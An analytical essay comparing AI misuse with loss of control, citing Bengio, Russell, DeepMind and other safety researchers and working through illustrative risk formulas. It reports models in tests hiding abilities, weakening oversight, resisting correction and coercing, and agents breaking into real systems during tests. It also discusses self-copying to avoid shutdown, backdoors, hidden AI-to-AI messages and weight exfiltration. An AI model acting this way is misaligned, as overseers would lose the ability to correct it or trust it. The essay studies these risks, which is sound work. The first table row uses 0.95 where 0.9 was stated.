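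Misuse and loss of control differ in how much science is missing, how much experience people can draw on, how much warning they would get before a catastrophe, whether deterrence works, and whether one success settles the matter.

### Science and experience

Loss of control poses more unsolved scientific problems than misuse does. In his FAQ, Bengio wrote that over a decade of research on alignment (getting AI to pursue what people intend) had produced little that was reassuring. He argued that a system that understands what people want won't necessarily do it. Training a model on human ratings teaches it to please and convince the raters, which may lead it to deceive them.

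Defences against misuse also have gaps. The ideal defence would be a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for avoiding severe harm from AGI, reports that researchers have not yet managed to remove a dangerous ability entirely. Removing one might also damage useful abilities. But governments can reduce misuse without waiting for this research, whereas they have no comparable tool against a superhuman system that has already escaped control.

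People clearly have more experience handling misuse than loss of control, but that experience is with attackers who have human abilities. Bengio noted that societies developed their protections against crime to defend against humans, and that it isn't clear how well these would work against a stronger intelligence. An attacker who uses AGI falls somewhere between an ordinary criminal and such an intelligence, because investigators would recognise his motives and perhaps his purchases, but not necessarily his methods.

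### Warning and deterrence

Researchers currently get clearer warnings about loss of control than about misuse. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Musheno writes that models in staged tests have hidden their abilities, weakened oversight, resisted correction and used coercion to reach their goals. Musheno doesn't take this as evidence that released models are malicious.

Some warnings have come from outside the laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking test broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, reported in August that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. These were failures of control, since nobody had meant the systems to attack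 those organisations. They fell well short of a full loss of control, because people could still stop the agents.

Developers can study the records of such incidents and rerun the tests with changes, but nobody can do that with a terrorist, whose intentions usually stay private until he acts.

This advantage could disappear as AI gets more capable. If a model can hide its abilities from testers, passing a test is weaker evidence that it is safe, and a catastrophe could follow many good results. Shah and colleagues rely on the assumption that AI will improve without large sudden jumps, so that researchers can find flaws in their safety methods as capabilities grow.

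Deterrence is harder to compare. Nobody knows how to deter an AI system, so deterrence against loss of control has to work on developers. Threatening to shut a system down might only give it a reason to hide or copy itself, since staying in operation helps with almost any goal. Developers are few, governments know who they are, and they have money, reputations and lives to lose. Deterrence is weaker when a company believes a rival will take the same risk anyway.

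Deterrence makes ordinary misuse easier to handle than loss of control. But misuse by attackers who want everyone dead may be harder to handle than loss of control, because they have little to fear from punishment.

### Whether one success is enough

If researchers found a design that kept AI under control, every developer who wanted to stay in control could copy it. Governments, however, would have to keep preventing misuse for as long as anyone had access to a dangerous system.

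Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that researchers fail to find a safe design and people lose control, and that the danger ends if the researchers succeed. Suppose also that misuse has a 1 per cent chance per year of causing a catastrophe. Loss of control looks far more dangerous at first. But the accumulated risk from misuse passes 20 per cent after 23 years and reaches almost 40 per cent after 50. (These figures are invented, and the yearly risk could fall if defences improved.)

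The contrast is probably less sharp than this, because a design that is safe for one generation of AI could fail for a much more capable one. Shah and colleagues plan only for abilities that could plausibly arise over the next several increases in scale, and leave more powerful systems for later.

### Removing one risk from Bengio's formula

The formula in the FAQ can show how much we would gain by solving one problem and leaving the other unsolved. Its inputs are the chances of affordable superhuman AI (PA), deliberate misuse (PB), dangerous misalignment (PC) and successful defence (PD). For illustration only, we can set PA to 0.5, PB to 0.9, PC to 0.5 and PD to 0.8.

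| What changes | Calculation | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.2 | 9.5% |
| No unintended misalignment (PC = 0) | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 | 9% |
| No deliberate misuse (PB = 0) | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 | 5% |
| No unintended misalignment, and aligned AI helps defenders (PD = 0.95) | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.05 | 2.25% |
| No unintended misalignment, but obedient AI helps attackers more (PD = 0.7) | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.3 | 13.5% |

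If defences stay the same, eliminating deliberate misuse cuts the risk of catastrophe almost in half, while eliminating misalignment barely reduces it, because somebody would probably order an AGI to cause a catastrophe anyway.

The order can reverse if solving alignment also gives defenders AI that they can trust. With PD at 0.95, the risk falls to 2.25 per cent, less than half of what remains after eliminating misuse. The two options reduce risk equally when PD is about 0.89. With these numbers, someone who expects aligned AI to cut the chance that defences fail from 20 to 10 per cent should prioritise alignment, while someone who expects it to fall only to 15 per cent should prioritise misuse.

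Attackers could use aligned AI too. If it made their attacks harder to stop and PD fell to 0.7, the risk would be 13.5 per cent, higher than before anyone solved alignment. The most important question here is therefore whether aligned AI helps defenders or attackers more, and the answer is still in dispute.

The formula also uses a single value of PD for both dangers, although a defence might work against only one of them. Suppose defences stopped 80 per cent of catastrophes that people order but only 60 per cent of those that a misaligned system pursues on its own. Eliminating misuse would then leave a risk of 10 per cent, and eliminating misalignment would leave 9 per cent, even if aligned AI did not help defenders.

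The high value of PB also matters. If PB were 0.3 and everything else stayed as in the first row, eliminating misalignment would leave a risk of 3 per cent, and eliminating misuse would leave a risk of 5 per cent.

### A safe design that people can ignore

A scientific discovery alone would not bring PC down to zero, because one careless person anywhere is enough to make a superhuman AI dangerously misaligned.

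Bengio was quite confident in 2023 that researchers could build a superhuman "oracle", a system that answers questions but has no goals and takes no actions. However, somebody could then write a wrapper, a fairly simple program that repeatedly queries the oracle for the next step toward some goal, carries out that step and feeds back the result. Together, the wrapper and oracle behave like an agent, although the oracle still has no goals. Auto-GPT was a wrapper of this kind around ChatGPT. It wasn't dangerous, because ChatGPT was not more intelligent than people.

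He concluded that a recipe for safe and useful AI is not enough, and that societies also need political and social conditions that make anyone unlikely to ignore it. Elsewhere in the FAQ, he asked how anyone could be sure that nobody would program a superhuman AI with the goal of surviving.

This removes part of the advantage that loss of control seemed to have. Suppose 20 companies can build AGI and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of using the safe design. The chance that all 20 use it is only 36 per cent. Researchers could improve those odds by making the safe design cheap and as useful as its rivals, since few companies want to lose control. But that would not stop someone who writes the wrapper in order to cause harm.

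Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had made a related point in *Human Compatible* (2019). The book proposes machines that try to satisfy human preferences but are uncertain what those preferences are. Such a machine would let people switch it off, because someone who tries to do so has probably noticed it doing something wrong. Russell wanted rules that require safe designs. He expected the software industry to find them painful and wrote that they would be "intolerable for Dr. Evil", a villain who plots world domination.

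Russell thought the main danger was that this villain's plot would fail, because the villain would lose control of a poorly designed system that already had an evil objective and access to weapons. On this view, misuse is one way people could lose control of AGI.

Russell regarded this as a very serious policing problem, and he was not encouraged by the record on cybercrime. He cited an estimate of more than two billion victims and a yearly cost of about $600 billion. As a first step, he suggested an international campaign against cybercrime, which could become a model for preventing uncontrolled AI. He agreed that people should use AI against malicious AI, but he was hardly reassured by the thought of humans huddling in bunkers while superintelligences fought, even if some were on our side. He also hoped people would come to see creating uncontrolled AI as a suicidal act, like creating a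 pandemic germ. That view might deter a criminal who wants money or power, but not somebody who wants everyone to die, including himself.

In the slides for a later lecture, *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, Russell wrote that provably beneficial AI is possible but misuse and overuse are "completely unsolved". By overuse he means people delegating so much to machines that they lose their skills and independence. Russell is more optimistic about the science of control than many of his colleagues, so it is significant that he didn't consider misuse the easier problem.

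### How alignment can make misuse easier

Russell's villain fails because his system is badly designed. Progress in alignment could solve that problem for him too.

The philosophy paper *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) presents the two risks as a dilemma. It concerns AI systems that are better than people at virtually every kind of intellectual work. If such a system is misaligned, it might take power away from humanity, because power helps with almost any goal. If it is aligned with its operators, they could use it to dominate everybody else. Misuse on this scale seems to require at least some alignment, because the operators couldn't carry out a long plan through a system that didn't follow their instructions.

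Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think alignment by definition creates a danger of misuse, because a system aligned with everyone's interests would not help one group against the rest. They also distinguish static alignment, where a system's goals match what people want now, from dynamic alignment, where its goals change as people's do. Static alignment makes it harder to direct a system through a long series of harmful steps. But the system becomes misaligned as soon as people change their minds, which could happen because they realize they chose its goals badly.

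Their main concern is that most of the methods developers actually use work for anyone with enough access to the model. In feedback training, people or another AI rate a model's answers, and developers adjust the model to get better ratings, aiming to make it helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make a model more useful to everyone, including murderers. Training for harmlessness is supposed to stop the model from helping them, but a small amount of further training can undo this. The developers of constitutional AI, a method in which an AI gives the feedback, acknowledged that their method also makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

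Representation engineering changes a model's behaviour by altering the activity in its network that corresponds to a concept such as honesty. It can make a model either more honest or less honest. It requires access to the model's internals, so for now only the developer, or someone else who has the weights, can use it.

Corrigibility is the clearest example of the problem. A corrigible system accepts correction from people, which is valuable if its developers have made a mistake, but it would also accept new goals from a thief or a dictator. A system that resisted all attempts to redirect it would prevent a thief from changing its goals, but it would also prevent its developers from fixing it.

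Other methods need not involve this tradeoff. Robustness research aims to keep a model's behaviour stable when it receives strange or hostile inputs, which makes the model harder to trick without giving anyone finer control over it. If the developers chose bad goals, however, those would be stable too. AI control means limiting the harm a system can do even if it is misaligned. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also suggest systems whose goals are limited in time and scope, since these have less reason to seek power.

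The argument is stronger for a would-be dictator than for a mass murderer, because a dictator needs a system that will keep obeying him for years. Someone who wants everyone dead might succeed even with a system that escaped his control, as long as it did enough damage first. He would still need some cooperation from it, such as honest answers about how to grow a microbe, but much less than a dictator would.

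It is also unclear how much extra misuse alignment researchers are responsible for, since companies would train their models to be helpful anyway because customers pay for help. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung say that their conclusion is speculative and covers only a few techniques. They don't recommend giving up on alignment, since a method that makes misuse somewhat more likely may still be worth using if it reduces the danger of a takeover by more.

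### Ngo's case for dropping the distinction

People who describe a tradeoff assume that misuse and misalignment are separate. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk that drew on his research at OpenAI, Ngo (2024) argued that it would be better to stop dividing them. People now use AI as a tool, but someone misusing an AI agent would tell it to pursue a goal by itself. After that, its behaviour could look just like that of a misaligned agent that had come up with the goal on its own.

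Ngo finds the same overlap in technical work. A company has to monitor its users to prevent misuse and its AI to prevent misalignment, and it can use much of the same equipment for both. A model that behaves well until something makes it switch to a hidden plan is hard to detect for the same reasons as a model with a backdoor, which is a secret trigger that somebody planted. One AI making another misbehave by sending it a hidden message is much like a person jailbreaking a model.

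Ngo thinks that for governments, it matters more who is involved. Anyone worried about terrorists making biological weapons has reason to oppose open models. But armed forces have probably made most of the worst biological weapons, and they will have AI whether or not it is open. Someone worried mainly about armed forces might favour open models, because these help defenders. Ngo therefore suggests focusing on "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AIs that try to grab power illegitimately. Most of the time, he says, the rest of us wouldn't need to know whether the humans or the AIs were in charge.

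Others had criticised the categories before him. Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, described a scenario she considered likely, in which AI gives some people what they want at the expense of distant or future resources that they don't own or care about. *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, a forum post, points out that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but that most people are selfish enough to accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit. Calling the result an accident makes an obvious risk sound unforeseeable, while calling it misuse suggests that someone wanted to destroy the world.

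Shah and colleagues, writing after Ngo's talk but not in reply to it, keep the distinction between a bad human and a bad AI because the two call for different safeguards. They accept that many cases will be mixed. For example, a misaligned AI might recruit a criminal to help smuggle its weights out of the company. In such cases they would combine the safeguards against both.

Ngo is persuasive about how to respond once an agent is at work, because whoever has to stop it may not know or care where its goal came from. The distinction between misuse and loss of control is more useful when somebody is deciding what to build and what to ask it to do. One way to draw it is to ask whether the person responsible would have used a safe design if one had been available. Better science could prevent a disaster caused by a careless company, which would have used the safe design, but a murderer would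 not have used it, so somebody has to keep the system away from him. The idea of a misaligned coalition also leaves out the attacker in Bengio's argument, since a person who wants everyone dead isn't trying to grab power.

### Measures that help with both risks, and measures that don't

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call a measure a "uniform improvement" if it reduces one risk without increasing the other. Most of their examples are political rather than technical. The table covers several of these along with the technical measures, and its ratings are rough judgements.

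| Measure | Effect on misuse | Effect on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring users and AI agents | Reduces it | Reduces it |
| Protecting weights from theft | Reduces it | Reduces it, by making it harder for a system to copy itself elsewhere |
| Independent tests before release | Reduces it | Reduces it, unless the system can deceive the testers |
| Easing the race between developers | Reduces it | Reduces it |
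| Robustness research | Reduces it | Usually reduces it, but makes badly chosen goals harder to correct |
| Training AI to follow instructions more closely | May increase it | Reduces it |
| Publishing weights | Increases it | Unclear |

Monitoring and access limits help with both risks because they work whether the bad intention comes from a person or from the AI. Shah and colleagues would treat a powerful AI like an employee who may be working against the company, and give it only the access it needs. A company that does this is also better protected against a human employee who wants to steal the model.

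Racing makes companies more likely to be careless about both risks. A company in a hurry may skip testing what terrorists could do with its model and whether the model hides its goals. Slowing down would also give regulators time to catch up. Liability helps with both risks, as long as the company has to pay whether a user or the AI was at fault.

Publishing a model's weights is the hardest case. It makes misuse easier and makes it harder to ensure that everyone who runs the model keeps it aligned, but it also lets researchers with little money study alignment on strong models. Whether that benefit outweighs the risks depends on how capable the model is. It may well do so if the model can't yet do catastrophic harm, but not if the model could guide a novice through making a plague.

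The two risks also differ in when governments can act on them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that misuse depends more on social conditions than a sudden AI takeover does. Once a system has both the goal of disempowering humanity and the ability to do it, police and courts can't do much, so safeguards against a sudden takeover have to work before anyone switches the system on. The outcome of misuse still depends a good deal on who has access, what they want, what else they can obtain and who is watching them. Institutions would also have longer to respond if the loss of control were gradual, with people handing over more decisions each year.
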